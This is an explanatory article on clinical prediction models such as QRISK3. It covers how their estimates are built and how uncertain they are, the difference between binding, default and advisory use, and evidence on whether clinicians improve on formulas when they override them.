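# Binding, default and advisory use of clinical prediction models, and when to override them for one patient

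## What is a clinical prediction model, and when is it binding, a default or advice?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate a risk, or a quantity such as the length of a hospital stay. Doctors use these models to judge who should take a preventive drug, insurers use them to judge how long to pay for care, and transplant services use them to rank people on waiting lists. The estimate is based on what happened to other patients, and the current patient may differ from them in ways that the model does not use but a relative may know about. How much the estimate should count depends partly on its accuracy and partly on its role, because some health systems let a score settle the decision while others only show it to the doctor.

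### How past patients become a number

Some clinical prediction models estimate the chance that a patient already has a condition (diagnosis), and others the chance that the patient will develop one (prognosis). Developers build them with ordinary regression or machine learning (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*). QRISK3, a widely used British model, estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. Under the guideline *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), doctors offer a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) to people whose score is 10% or more.

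Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, built the model from the records of 7.89 million people aged 25 to 84 at 981 general practices in England. None of them had cardiovascular disease at the start, and none was taking a statin. The researchers searched the later records for a first diagnosis of coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode) and found 363,565 cases. They then fitted a Cox model, a standard regression method for the time until an event, which gives each characteristic a weight. The inputs include age, ethnic origin, the deprivation of the home postcode, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, family history of early heart disease, and diagnoses such as diabetes and migraine. Women and men have separate equations,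 but both have this form:

10-year risk = 1 − S^exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here S is the probability that a person with baseline characteristics stays free of the disease for ten years, each x is a characteristic, and each w is its weight. For a man of the group's average age, heavy smoking multiplies the rate of disease by 2.21. If his ten-year risk would be 5% as a non-smoker, it is 1 − 0.95^2.21, or about 10.7%, as a heavy smoker, which is high enough that he would be offered a statin.

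Only 28.5% of the women and 24.6% of the men had a full record of body mass index, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking, so the researchers filled the gaps with values estimated from the rest of the data. About 2.1 million of the 7.89 million people had at least ten years of follow-up.

These 7.89 million people are QRISK3's reference class, the past patients whose outcomes are used to predict a new patient's. In effect, the model sorts them by the characteristics it uses, so a patient's estimate can change when the modellers add a characteristic, even if the patient hasn't changed. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues give the example of a 48-year-old non-smoker with migraine and treated high blood pressure. The previous model, QRISK2, didn't include migraine and put his risk at 9.2%. Adding migraine and several other conditions raises the estimate to 11%, above the 10% line. A version that also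 includes how much his blood pressure varies between readings gives 9.5%, which is below the line again.

A reference class also excludes some people. The QRISK3 study left out people who had no postcode-linked deprivation score, some of whom were homeless. A doctor who enters a homeless patient's details into QRISK3 will still get a risk estimate, but it is based on data from people with addresses.

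### Well calibrated, and wrong about many people

Two properties describe how good a model's estimates are. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about 20% of patients with an estimate of 20% should have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic. If every patient who had the outcome is paired with every patient who did not, the c-statistic is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

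Suppose a model gives each of a practice's 100 patients a 10% risk of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and ten of them do. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish between patients at higher and lower risk. Suppose also that 50 of the patients have a trait the model does not use, and that nine of the ten who had an event are among them. The risk was 18% for patients with the trait and 2% for the rest. The 10% estimate was eight percentage points too low for the first group and eight points too high for the second, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

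A finer model that uses the trait predicts risks of 18% and 2%, and is also perfectly calibrated. Its c-statistic is 0.72 (counting ties as half), compared with 0.5 for the cruder model. If the practice offers statins at a predicted risk of 10% or more, the cruder model leads to 100 offers. The finer model leads to 50, which reach nine of the ten people who would have an event without the drug, along with 41 who would have stayed well without it.

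A clinical prediction model can be well calibrated for a population but poorly calibrated for smaller groups within it, as Riley, Pate and colleagues point out in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023). They doubt that anyone can achieve calibration in every such group without enormous amounts of data. The estimate for any one patient is also uncertain, and most calculators do not display that uncertainty.

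When Hippisley-Cox and colleagues tested QRISK3 on 2.67 million people from 328 other practices, the average predicted risk was 4.7% in women and 6.4% in men, while the observed risks were 5.8% and 7.5%. The researchers judged the calibration good because predicted and observed risks were close in each tenth of the population, sorted by score. But an average shortfall of about one percentage point matters for someone who scores 9.5%. The c-statistic was 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men, yet NICE's guideline committee agreed that no tool of this kind is very good at distinguishing people who will have an event from those who will not. The c-statistic was high partly because the population was aged 25 to 84, and almost any model will rank an 80-year-old above a 30-year-old. Among people with type 2 diabetes, who are more alike, it fell to 0.70.

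### From a prediction to a decision

A QRISK3 score of 11% predicts that about 11 of every 100 people with the same characteristics will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. The score alone does not establish that any of them should take a statin. That also depends on how much the drug is expected to help, its harms and costs, how it compares with the alternatives, and how much each of these matters to the patient.

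Choosing a decision threshold, the predicted value at which the recommended action changes, means weighing the benefits of acting against the harms and burden. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reported NICE's estimates of the benefit of statins. Of every 1,000 people who take one, about 20 avoid heart disease or a stroke over ten years if their starting risk is 5%, about 40 if it is 10%, and about 70 if it is 20%. So at 10%, 25 people take a daily tablet for ten years for one of them to avoid an event, and at 5%, 50 people do. The 7.89 million records cannot establish whether treatment is worthwhile at 25 people per event avoided but not at 50. As for harms, NICE reports that about 16% of people on high-intensity statins have muscle pain, but that the drug causes only about one in 12 of those cases, or roughly 13 per 1,000 people treated.

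The 10% line is based as much on economics and practicality as on medicine. *Investigating the Agreement Between Cardiovascular Disease Risk Calculators*, a study of people with schizophrenia, attributes the line to health-economic modelling. When NICE's committee reviewed the line in 2023, it found that statins are also cost effective below 10%, but didn't lower it. Only about half of the people above 10% were on lipid-lowering treatment, and the committee thought that raising this share would do more good than offering statins to people with less to gain.

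American guidance sets different thresholds. The 2026 guideline on blood lipids uses a model named PREVENT-ASCVD. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and considers it reasonable from 3%. These percentages refer to heart attack and stroke. QRISK3 also counts angina, which made up 41.8% of the events in the data behind it, so the British and American figures do not measure the same thing. Thresholds also have to change when the model changes. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) reports that PREVENT-ASCVD gives estimates 40% to 50% lower than the older American equations, and that a 3% threshold now selects about as many adults as 5% did with those equations.

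A patient can also set his own threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. Another man with the same estimated risk might dread the biopsy more than the cancer and set his threshold at 15%. Both can accept the estimate and still decide differently. An override is a decision to depart from what the model's output recommends for a particular patient. A doctor might override because the patient weighs the outcomes differently or because the estimate looks wrong for this patient, but only the second reason requires evidence that the estimate is off.

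### Binding, default and advisory use

Different organisations can treat the same score as binding, as a default or as advice. These uses differ in what happens if the clinician does nothing and in how hard it is to depart from the score. The table compares them on both points for a 10% statin threshold. Its binding and default arrangements are invented for illustration.

| Use | If the clinician does nothing | Cost of departing | The 10% threshold used this way |
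|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | The output takes effect | Prohibitive: a rule forbids it, or the cost makes it rare | An insurer pays for statins only at 10% or more, and the doctor of a patient at 8% has to win an appeal |
| Default | The output takes effect | Low: a click, or a line of explanation | Software issues a prescription at 10% unless the doctor cancels it |
| Advisory | Nothing follows | Little or none | The score appears on the screen and the doctor decides |

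Whether a model's output is binding depends on how hard it is for the clinician to depart from it. If departing is forbidden or would bring severe consequences, the output is binding, regardless of what would happen if the clinician did nothing. If departing is easy, the output is a default when it takes effect without the clinician acting, and advice when it doesn't. Defaults and advice lead to different results only on one side of the treatment threshold. If the doctor does nothing, a patient with a score of 12% leaves with a statin prescription under a default but not under advice, while a patient at 8% leaves without one in either case.

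How a model's output is worded is separate from whether its use is binding, a default or advisory. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* follows Reilly and Evans in distinguishing assistive rules, which give a probability, from directive rules, which specify a course of action. A message that reads "prescribe a statin" is directive, but its use is advisory if the doctor can close it and move on. If an insurer refuses payment because of a bare "8%", the use is binding even though the output is assistive.

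Who may depart from the score also varies. Under advisory or default use, the treating clinician's decision is usually enough. Under binding use, the decision tends to move to a reviewer, who checks the case for an insurer or hospital without treating the patient, or to a panel of clinicians that rules on requests for an exception. The treating clinician can then only apply. Patients can refuse treatment under all three arrangements, because treatment needs consent, and a family may refuse for a patient who cannot decide. But refusal can only stop a treatment that the score favours, so when a binding score withholds care, the family has to persuade whoever controls the exception.

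### Formal status and status in practice

A model's formal status is the status that written rules give it. QRISK3 is formally advisory. NICE states that its recommendations are not mandatory and do not override the duty to decide with the patient, and with family and carers, what suits the individual. Under the guideline, doctors should not rule out a statin just because a score is below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for one or the score may be too low. The guideline lists groups whose risk such tools may underestimate, including people with HIV and people who have recently stopped smoking. A patient who scores above 10% may decline a statin, and the doctor then records the choice and advises a later reassessment.

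Prescribing figures suggest that QRISK is also advisory in practice. HQIP's *CVDPREVENT Annual Audit Report* (2025), a national audit of general practice records in England, covers people without cardiovascular disease who have a QRISK score above 10%, chronic kidney disease or higher-risk diabetes. In March 2025, 56.7% of them had a current prescription for lipid-lowering treatment. A binding rule would not leave more than four in ten untreated. However, the figure only loosely measures how often doctors depart from the score, because some of these people qualify through a diagnosis alone, and NICE says it does not know whether untreated patients were never offered treatment, declined it or stopped taking it.

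A model's formal and practical status can differ when someone penalizes departures from it without changing the rule. NICE's quality standard *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (updated 2025) treats prescribing a statin or similar drug to adults with a risk of 10% or more as a mark of good care. Local health bodies can pay practices for meeting such measures. NHS Somerset's *Somerset ScoreCard Cardiovascular Indicator Supporting Tool* (2025) describes a scheme that rewards practices for meeting two of three cholesterol indicators from the national audit. If an indicator counts prescriptions above a risk score, a patient who declines after a careful conversation lowers the practice's result as much as one the doctor forgot. The penalty is small here, and the prescribing figures suggest that it doesn't make the threshold binding in practice. Penalties can be much larger,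 as when an American insurer tied staff targets to the lengths of stay predicted by a tool named nH Predict.

A formally binding score can also work like a default in practice, if the panel grants nearly every exception that clinicians request. How often clinicians depart from a score is only a first clue to its real status, because those who follow it in 98% of cases may be afraid to depart from it or may simply agree with it. To tell which, one has to check whether the doctors in the other 2% of cases had to justify the decision to a manager, how long the appeal took, and who paid for the care in the meantime.

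## What does a prediction say about one patient?

People who contest a score often argue that this patient is different from the patients whose records were used to build the model. Psychologists were debating in the 1940s whether we can learn anything about one member of a group from the group's record, and the arguments on both sides also apply to clinical prediction models.

### Whether a group's rate applies to one person

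In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is a mistake to conclude that one particular boy from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He wrote that causation in psychology is "always personal and never actuarial". He thought the pattern of the boy's own life determines whether he reoffends, and that someone who knew all the causes could predict it perfectly, barring accidents.

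Paul Meehl, an American psychologist best known for comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, quoted this passage in a 1954 book. Recht (2025) writes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl agreed that every case is unique but did not accept that this rules out learning from a group. A clinician may guess correctly because of something unusual about a patient, but once the guess is a definite forecast, anyone can count how often such forecasts come true. Recht adds that Allport himself wrote of the boy's "chances", which are probabilities, so the open question is whether counting past cases is a useful way to estimate them.

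The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill took a stronger position in 1952. He argued that if patients were so unlike one another that a statistician had nothing to count, doctors would have no basis for choosing a treatment either, because they also rely on what happened to earlier patients, sometimes only two or three. Recht places Meehl between Allport and Hill, but closer to Hill.

Allport's argument depends on someone knowing all the causes, and a doctor never does. Suppose a patient has to choose between two operations, and 2% of similar patients died after the first and 20% after the second. He will have only one operation, and he will either survive it or not, but he still has good reason to prefer the first. The group rates matter to him because nobody yet knows anything better about his case. Allport is still right that the estimate should change if better knowledge becomes available.

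### Which group?

Even someone who accepts that group rates apply to individuals has to decide which group to use. Suppose an 82-year-old woman enters a rehabilitation centre after a hip fracture. The centre's records show an average stay of 17 days for all hip-fracture patients, 20 days for those over 80, 16 days for those over 80 who walked unaided before the fall, and 19 days for those who also lived alone. She belongs to all four groups. Each average is correct, but the records alone do not show which one to use to predict her stay.

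Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, apply it to clinical models and conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. A patient belongs to infinitely many subgroups, and a model estimates the risk in the subgroup that shares the patient's values for the predictors the model's developers chose. This is why the QRISK estimate for the 48-year-old man with migraine rose when the researchers added that condition and others to the model.

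A narrower group can match the patient more closely, but it contains fewer people, so the estimate of its risk is less certain. If 20% of 10,000 similar patients had the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the group's risk runs from about 19% to 21%. With 100 patients it runs from 13% to 29%, and with ten patients from 6% to 51%. A group that matched the patient in every respect would contain only that patient, whose outcome is not yet known.

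*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes how a model can "smooth" the rate in one category by using people in other categories, in a way that depends on the model's assumptions. A regression might assume, for instance, that living alone adds the same number of days at 65 as at 85. Smoothing makes it possible to produce an estimate for a rare kind of patient, but the estimate is only as good as the assumption.

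### The claim that individual risks are too uncertain to use

Imrey and Dawid were responding to a dispute in forensic psychiatry, where courts use scores to judge whether a violent offender will be violent again. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke examined two such tools, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 offenders had been violent again, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for that group. Hart and colleagues then calculated an interval for an individual in the category by replacing 116 with 1 in the formula, which gave 3% to 91%. They found similarly wide intervals in every category and concluded that for individuals the results were "virtually meaningless". Imrey and Dawid point out that the same argument would count against medical prognosis and insurance rating.

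Mossman and Sellke (2007) replied in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'* that the calculation is meaningless. The formula measures how far a percentage found in a sample may be from the percentage in the whole population. The 35% came from 116 people, so the sample size is 116, whichever member of the group a court is considering. For example, the chance of drawing a card that isn't a diamond from a full deck is exactly 75%, but putting 75% and a sample size of 1 into the formula gives an interval of 12% to 99%. The only uncertainty is about which card will be drawn.

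Imrey and Dawid say the confusion is between two kinds of interval. A confidence interval gives a range for a property of a population, such as its rate of reoffending, while a prediction interval gives a range for a single future observation. When that observation can only be yes or no, a wide prediction interval adds no information to the 35%.

Mossman and Sellke also asked what "individual risk" could mean when anyone knows only a person's category. Members of the category may well differ, but if nobody knows how, the differences can't guide a decision. They argue that even when the decision threshold falls inside the group's confidence interval, it is sensible to decide by whether the estimate is above or below the threshold. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) answered in *Authors' reply* that these tools inform life-and-death decisions about individuals, so their precision in individual cases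 matters.

The statistical replies refute the calculation, but they don't show that estimates for individuals are precise. Imrey and Dawid treat a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks. In a category with a 35% risk, everyone might be at 35%, or half might be at 5% and half at 65%. We can't tell which from the category's overall rate. Mossman and Sellke assume that the decision-maker knows only the category, but a doctor and the patient's family usually know more.

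### Chance in the outcome

An estimate can be a poor guide to one patient because of chance in the outcome, sampling error in the model, the developers' choice of modelling method, or predictors that the model lacks. More data reduces only some of these problems.

In their paper on uncertainty, Riley and colleagues use the example of CRASH, an online calculator for people admitted to hospital with a traumatic brain injury. It gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months. This estimate does not show whether the patient will be among the 59 in 100 who have a bad outcome or the 41 who do not.

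Two patients with the same values in the best possible model can still have different outcomes, and Barreñada and colleagues note that this does not invalidate the prediction. So one patient's outcome is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. If a doctor disregards the 59% estimate and the patient recovers well, the doctor may have noticed something important, or the patient may be one of the 41 in 100 who would recover well even if the estimate was right.

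### Sampling error

CRASH also displays a 95% interval for the 59%, which runs from 47.7% to 69.3%. This interval shows the uncertainty in the estimated risk that arises because a different sample of patients from the same population would have given the formula different weights. Every value in the interval is high, so the uncertainty may not matter much to a decision. Riley and colleagues contrast it with an interval of 8.1% to 89.1%, which would make it doubtful whether the model was precise enough to use for that patient.

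Researchers can measure this sampling error by bootstrapping, which means rebuilding the model many times from random samples of the original data. Riley and colleagues did this in their "multiverse" paper, using data on 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They first built a model with eight predictors, including age and blood pressure. Then they drew 40,830 records at random from the data, returning each record before drawing the next, so some patients appeared more than once and others not at all. They built a new model from these records by the same method, applied it to every original patient, and repeated the process to get 500 alternative models. For a patient whose original estimate was 20%, the alternative models gave between about 15% and 25%.

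They then did the same with a random subset of 500 patients, 35 of whom died. A patient with an original estimate of 20% could now get an estimate anywhere from about 0% to 80%. This instability was not visible in the c-statistic, which was 0.82 for the model built on the subset and 0.80 for the one built on the full data. The c-statistic summarises all the patients, so it can stay steady while individual estimates vary widely.

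Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning*, propose the classification instability index to measure how much this matters for decisions. The index is the proportion of the rebuilt models that put a patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model. If the original model puts a patient's risk above the 10% threshold and 170 of 1,000 rebuilt models put it below, her index is 0.17. Some instability close to the threshold is unavoidable. If a patient's estimate is 10.1% and the rebuilt models' estimates scatter evenly around it by a few percentage points, almost half of them will fall below 10%.

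In the heart-attack data, with a treatment threshold of 10%, the index was small for the large model except among patients whose estimates were very close to the threshold. For the model built on 500 patients, some people with an estimate of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in a different model. So a doctor who sees an estimate of 20% can't tell how secure the recommendation is without knowing how many patients the model was built on.

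The usual rules for how many patients a study needs do not guarantee stable estimates for individuals. Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability, which are those of a model's average estimate, its overall distribution of estimates, its estimates for subgroups and its estimates for individuals. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* that their earlier formula covers only the first two. For a model of breast cancer recurrence with six predictor terms, the formula gives a minimum of 355 women, but precise estimates for individuals may need considerably more. In a simulation by Riley and Collins, models built on 100 people gave estimates from 14% to 85% for a person whose true risk was about 50%. With 5,000 people, the estimates for such a person still varied by about ten percentage points either way.

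### The choice of method

A model built on millions of records, like QRISK3, has little sampling error. But however much data the developers have, choosing a different statistical method can change a patient's estimate.

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, tested this on 6,087 patients with leg symptoms that suggested deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Ultrasound confirmed a clot in 1,146 of them. They built five models from the same six predictors: ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the weights to guard against overfitting), a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. The models' c-statistics were close, from 0.81 to 0.84.

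The models' estimates for individual patients differed. One patient's estimated risk was 36% from logistic regression, 37% from the neural network and 3% from the random forest. Doctors commonly rule out a clot only when the risk is below about 2%, so this patient would have needed further tests under all three models. Another patient's estimates fell on both sides of that threshold: 0% from the random forest, 1.1% from logistic regression, 1.2% from the neural network, 2.8% from ridge regression and 10% from the support vector machine.

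Poor calibration explains part of this. The random forest and the support vector machine were visibly miscalibrated, and a careful developer would have corrected or rejected them. But logistic and ridge regression both had a c-statistic of 0.84, and ridge regression was only slightly miscalibrated, at the higher risks. With a 2% threshold, logistic regression correctly ruled out a clot in 31% of the patients who had none, about 1,500 people, and missed about 2% of the clots. Ridge regression put every patient above the threshold, so it did not rule out a clot in anyone.

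Yusufujiang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Li, Sperrin and colleagues. For patients with a QRISK3 score between 9.5% and 10.5%, random forests gave estimates of 2.9% to 9.2%, and neural networks gave estimates of 2.4% to 7.2%. All of these are below the 10% threshold for statins, which suggests that the methods disagreed about the general level of risk as well as about particular patients.

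Barreñada and colleagues compared the effect of such choices with that of sampling error. Their models estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, and the threshold for surgery was a risk of 10%. They used every combination of 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining or completing the data and three hospitals that supplied the patients, 594 in all. They trained each combination on 100 different samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 women.

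When only the sample changed, the range that held the middle 95% of a woman's estimates fell from an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients to 4 points with 10,000. When the method, the data definitions and the hospital changed too, the range still averaged 39 points with 10,000 patients, and for one woman it was 99 points. Although the average c-statistic was above 0.9, on average 11% of the models put a woman on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority.

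The 39 points are not the margin of error for any one model, because they include the effects of some choices that a good developer would avoid and of applying models trained in Rome or Malmö to women in Leuven. The researchers also generated the larger training sets artificially from about 1,000 real patients. On the other hand, every model used the same six predictors, so the study leaves out the effect of choosing different predictors, which is one of the choices that affect an estimate most directly.

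Barreñada and colleagues conclude that algorithms should inform care without dictating it, not that doctors should stop using them. A model that improves care across a population is worth using even if another model, equally good overall, would recommend the opposite for some of the same patients. But if its score is binding, some patients will get or lose treatment because of which of several equally good models the organisation happened to buy, whereas a doctor using an advisory score can treat 11% as a close call.

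### Predictors that the model lacks

Bootstrapping can't reveal which predictors a model is missing, because every rebuilt model uses the same ones. Trying another method on the same data can't either. In the earlier example of a practice whose patients all had an estimate of 10%, rebuilding the model repeatedly without the missing trait would not have separated the patients at 18% from those at 2%.

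A model can also include a predictor but use only part of the information in it. The five thrombosis models used D-dimer, a substance in the blood that rises when clots break down, only as above or below the laboratory's cut-off. They therefore did not distinguish a patient just over the cut-off from one at ten times that level, although their doctor could read both values in the notes.

Missing predictors can also make an outcome look more random than it is. In the heart-attack data, the model with eight predictors left about 79% of the variation in who died unexplained. Some of that variation may be impossible to predict, and some may reflect facts that nobody recorded. A doctor's examination or a daughter's account of her father's usual state can reduce the uncertainty by supplying some of those facts.

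### A predicted stay of 17 days

The same issues are easier to see in predictions of a quantity, such as days in hospital. Suppose similar patients stayed in a rehabilitation centre for 17 days on average, with a standard deviation of 8 days, and their stays followed a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. Then half of such patients need more than 17 days, and about two-thirds need between 9 and 25. About one in six needs more than 25 days, and about one in 44 needs more than 33.

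A new patient's stay of 25 days is therefore neither unusual nor evidence that the prediction was wrong. On day 17, half of the patients will still need care, for about six more days on average. The staff target at the insurer that used nH Predict was a margin of 1%, which is about four hours either side of 17 days. If that margin were applied to each patient separately, about one stay in 60 would fall within it.

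Data from more patients would not narrow this spread. With 400 past patients, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 16.2 to 17.8 days, and it would be ten times narrower with 40,000. But the standard deviation would still be 8 days, because it measures how much patients differ from one another. Only a predictor that helps explain why some patients stay longer can reduce it.

The bell curve is a simplification, because it implies that nearly 2% of patients stay less than zero days, and real stays tend to include a few very long ones. If the distribution has the same average and standard deviation but a long right-hand tail (a log-normal curve, for example), about 41% of patients need more than 17 days instead of half. About 14% need more than 25 days. More than 4% need more than 33 days, roughly twice as many as under the bell curve. An insurer or hospital that plans around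 the average would then be right slightly more often, but would underestimate the longest stays by more.

### Showing the variation, or declining to predict

Designers of prediction tools can display all this in several ways, or have the tool withhold a prediction. The table uses the 17-day example and assumes that the data came from 400 similar patients.

| Display | What the clinician sees | What it leaves out |
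|---|---|---|
| Single number | 17 days | How much patients vary, and how much data supports the figure |
| Interval for the average | 17 days (16.2 to 17.8) | How much patients vary, and the effects of method and missing predictors |
| Spread among similar patients | Half need more than 17 days, and one in six more than 25 | Where this patient falls in the spread, and how sure the developers are of it |
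| No prediction | Too few similar patients | Any estimate, although someone still has to decide |

Only about 8% of patients have stays within the interval in the second row, "16.2 to 17.8", but a manager could easily misread it as the range in which this patient's stay should fall. For length of stay, the third row is the most useful to a clinician.

Risks are different, because a percentage already describes how outcomes vary among similar patients. The percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. CRASH shows this uncertainty as an interval, but IMPACT, another calculator for brain injuries, gives a single number.

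In their paper on uncertainty, Riley and colleagues recommend that developers quantify and report the uncertainty of their estimates, partly because it can change a decision. In their example of the man who would choose a prostate biopsy at a risk of 5% or more, the model's equation puts his risk at 5.1%, which favours a biopsy. Averaging over all the estimates that the data would support gives 4.7%, which does not. Patients may also respond differently to the same interval. If the estimate is 0.5% but the interval reaches 10%, an 85-year-old with several illnesses may be content without more tests, while a healthy 40-year-old may want them.

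Whether patients should see the interval is less clear. Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing it by default, because many people already find a single risk hard to interpret and guidance on decision aids warns that uncertainty about the risk can be distressing. But the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know about the uncertainty. One representative recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival, and thought that an interval might have led to different treatment and would at least have left the family better informed. An interval shown to patients would usually cover only sampling error, because developers rarely calculate how other methods or other data would change the prediction.

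A tool can also be set to withhold a prediction. Barreñada and colleagues mention a rule that does this when the prediction's effective sample size is below ten, meaning that the estimate is less precise than the average outcome of ten similar patients. That threshold is low, since ten patients with a standard deviation of 8 days give an interval for the average of about 12 to 22 days.

Models abstain most often for people with unusual combinations of characteristics and for groups with few members in the data. Riley and colleagues cite a study by Fanconi and colleagues of patients starting chemotherapy, in which the estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. Withholding a prediction spares such patients a misleading number but also denies them any help the model gives to others.

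The rule also works only for characteristics that the model uses. QRISK3 does not use homelessness, so a homeless man of 60 with ordinary blood pressure would appear to have thousands of similar patients behind his score, and the rule would not withhold it. When a tool withholds a prediction under advisory use, the doctor decides without it. Under binding or default use, the organisation needs a further rule. An insurer that pays for the predicted number of days, for example, must decide in advance how many to pay for when there is no prediction.

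## Do clinicians improve on a model when they override it?

Researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. Doctors might still improve on a model by overriding it in the right cases, because they usually know things about a patient that the model does not use. Far fewer studies have tested whether experts' overrides improve a formula's predictions, which is what a doctor who doubts a score needs to know.

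### Clinicians against formulas

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical method predicted the same outcomes. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the statistical method did as well or better in every study, after correcting one that Meehl had scored in the clinicians' favour. In several, the clinicians had all the information used in the equation and more.

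Extra information did not always help. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted new students' grades from an aptitude score and their school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

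In Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale predicted the correct one of five outcome categories for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the hospital's psychiatric staff. Most of the items were themselves clinical judgements about the patient, which suggests that clinicians had noticed things that mattered, but a fixed formula combined them better than the staff did in conference.

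Grove later collected 136 studies of health and human behaviour, which contained 617 comparisons between clinicians and a formula. The clinicians always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. He counted a study for one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. Experience and training made little difference to how well clinicians did. Grove and colleagues' full report, published in 2000, adds that clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the data included a clinical interview.

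*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reached a similar result for mental health practitioners. Across 67 studies from 56 years of research, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. Their advantage was 13% in the most stringent set, which had 48 results.

Grove and Meehl argue that ties between the formula and clinicians should count in favour of the formula, because it costs less than a clinician's time. That argument makes sense for a parole board or an admissions committee, but it is weaker in a hospital, where a doctor will examine the patient anyway.

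### Why diagnostic rules did less well

A 2015 review of medical diagnosis came to a different conclusion. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that had applied both a rule and a doctor's judgement to the same patients, for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. For each method, they looked at how many patients it cleared (classified as free of the disease) and how many of the cleared patients had the disease after all.

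The studies contained 41 comparisons between a rule and doctors' judgement alone. In 33, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in seven of those the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed more diagnoses in six comparisons. It missed fewer in the other two, but only because it cleared fewer patients. Sanders and colleagues concluded that rules are rarely superior to clinical judgement.

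Sanders and colleagues disagree with Grove and Meehl partly because the reviewers counted errors differently. Grove reduced each study to a single difference in accuracy. Sanders and colleagues counted missed diagnoses and false alarms separately, so a rule with a more cautious threshold than the doctors' would look better on one measure and worse on the other. They think different thresholds explain most of the differences they found. The two reviews' results are also more alike than their conclusions. Nearly half of Grove's studies were ties, which he and Meehl describe as the formula being "equal or superior", and most of the diagnostic comparisons were ties on missed diagnoses.

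The tasks and the information differed too. Many of the older studies tested forecasts of behaviour, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and the person's later circumstances could affect the outcome. The doctors in the 2015 review judged whether a disease was already present, often after examining the patient. In many of the reviewed studies, they also recorded their findings on a structured form, which can itself make diagnosis more accurate.

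But the diagnostic studies were weak. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to be at high or unclear risk of bias on at least two of four counts. "Similar" meant that a statistical test found no difference, and a small study can easily miss a real one. Some flaws favoured the rules, since researchers often applied them to old records and may have known the diagnosis. Other flaws favoured the doctors. In three studies of ankle and foot injuries, the doctors probably knew that the patient would have an X-ray anyway or that they could order one, and in two of the three they appeared to need fewer X-rays than the Ottawa ankle rules. In a French randomised trial, where the decision had consequences, doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients when they decided for themselves and 79% when they applied the rules.

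In five further comparisons, the doctors knew the rule's result and could override it. In two of these, the rule alone missed more diagnoses than the doctors did and cleared a similar share of patients, so the doctors' judgement seems to have helped. In another two, the rule alone missed a similar share of diagnoses but cleared more patients, so the doctors' judgement led to unnecessary tests. Five comparisons are too few to establish when doctors improve on a rule.

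### Adding to a model without beating it

Clinicians often objected to Meehl's findings by saying that they use both statistical prediction and their own judgment, so they don't have to choose between them. Grove and Meehl reply that the two methods often disagree about a particular person. If an equation predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well and the admissions committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. Grove and Meehl think the school should follow whichever method has the better record.

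That reply assumes that someone must choose between two verdicts. The expert's opinion can also be used as one more predictor. Grove and Meehl accept that a formula may include a clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient is withdrawn. An opinion can be worth including even if it is less accurate than the formula.

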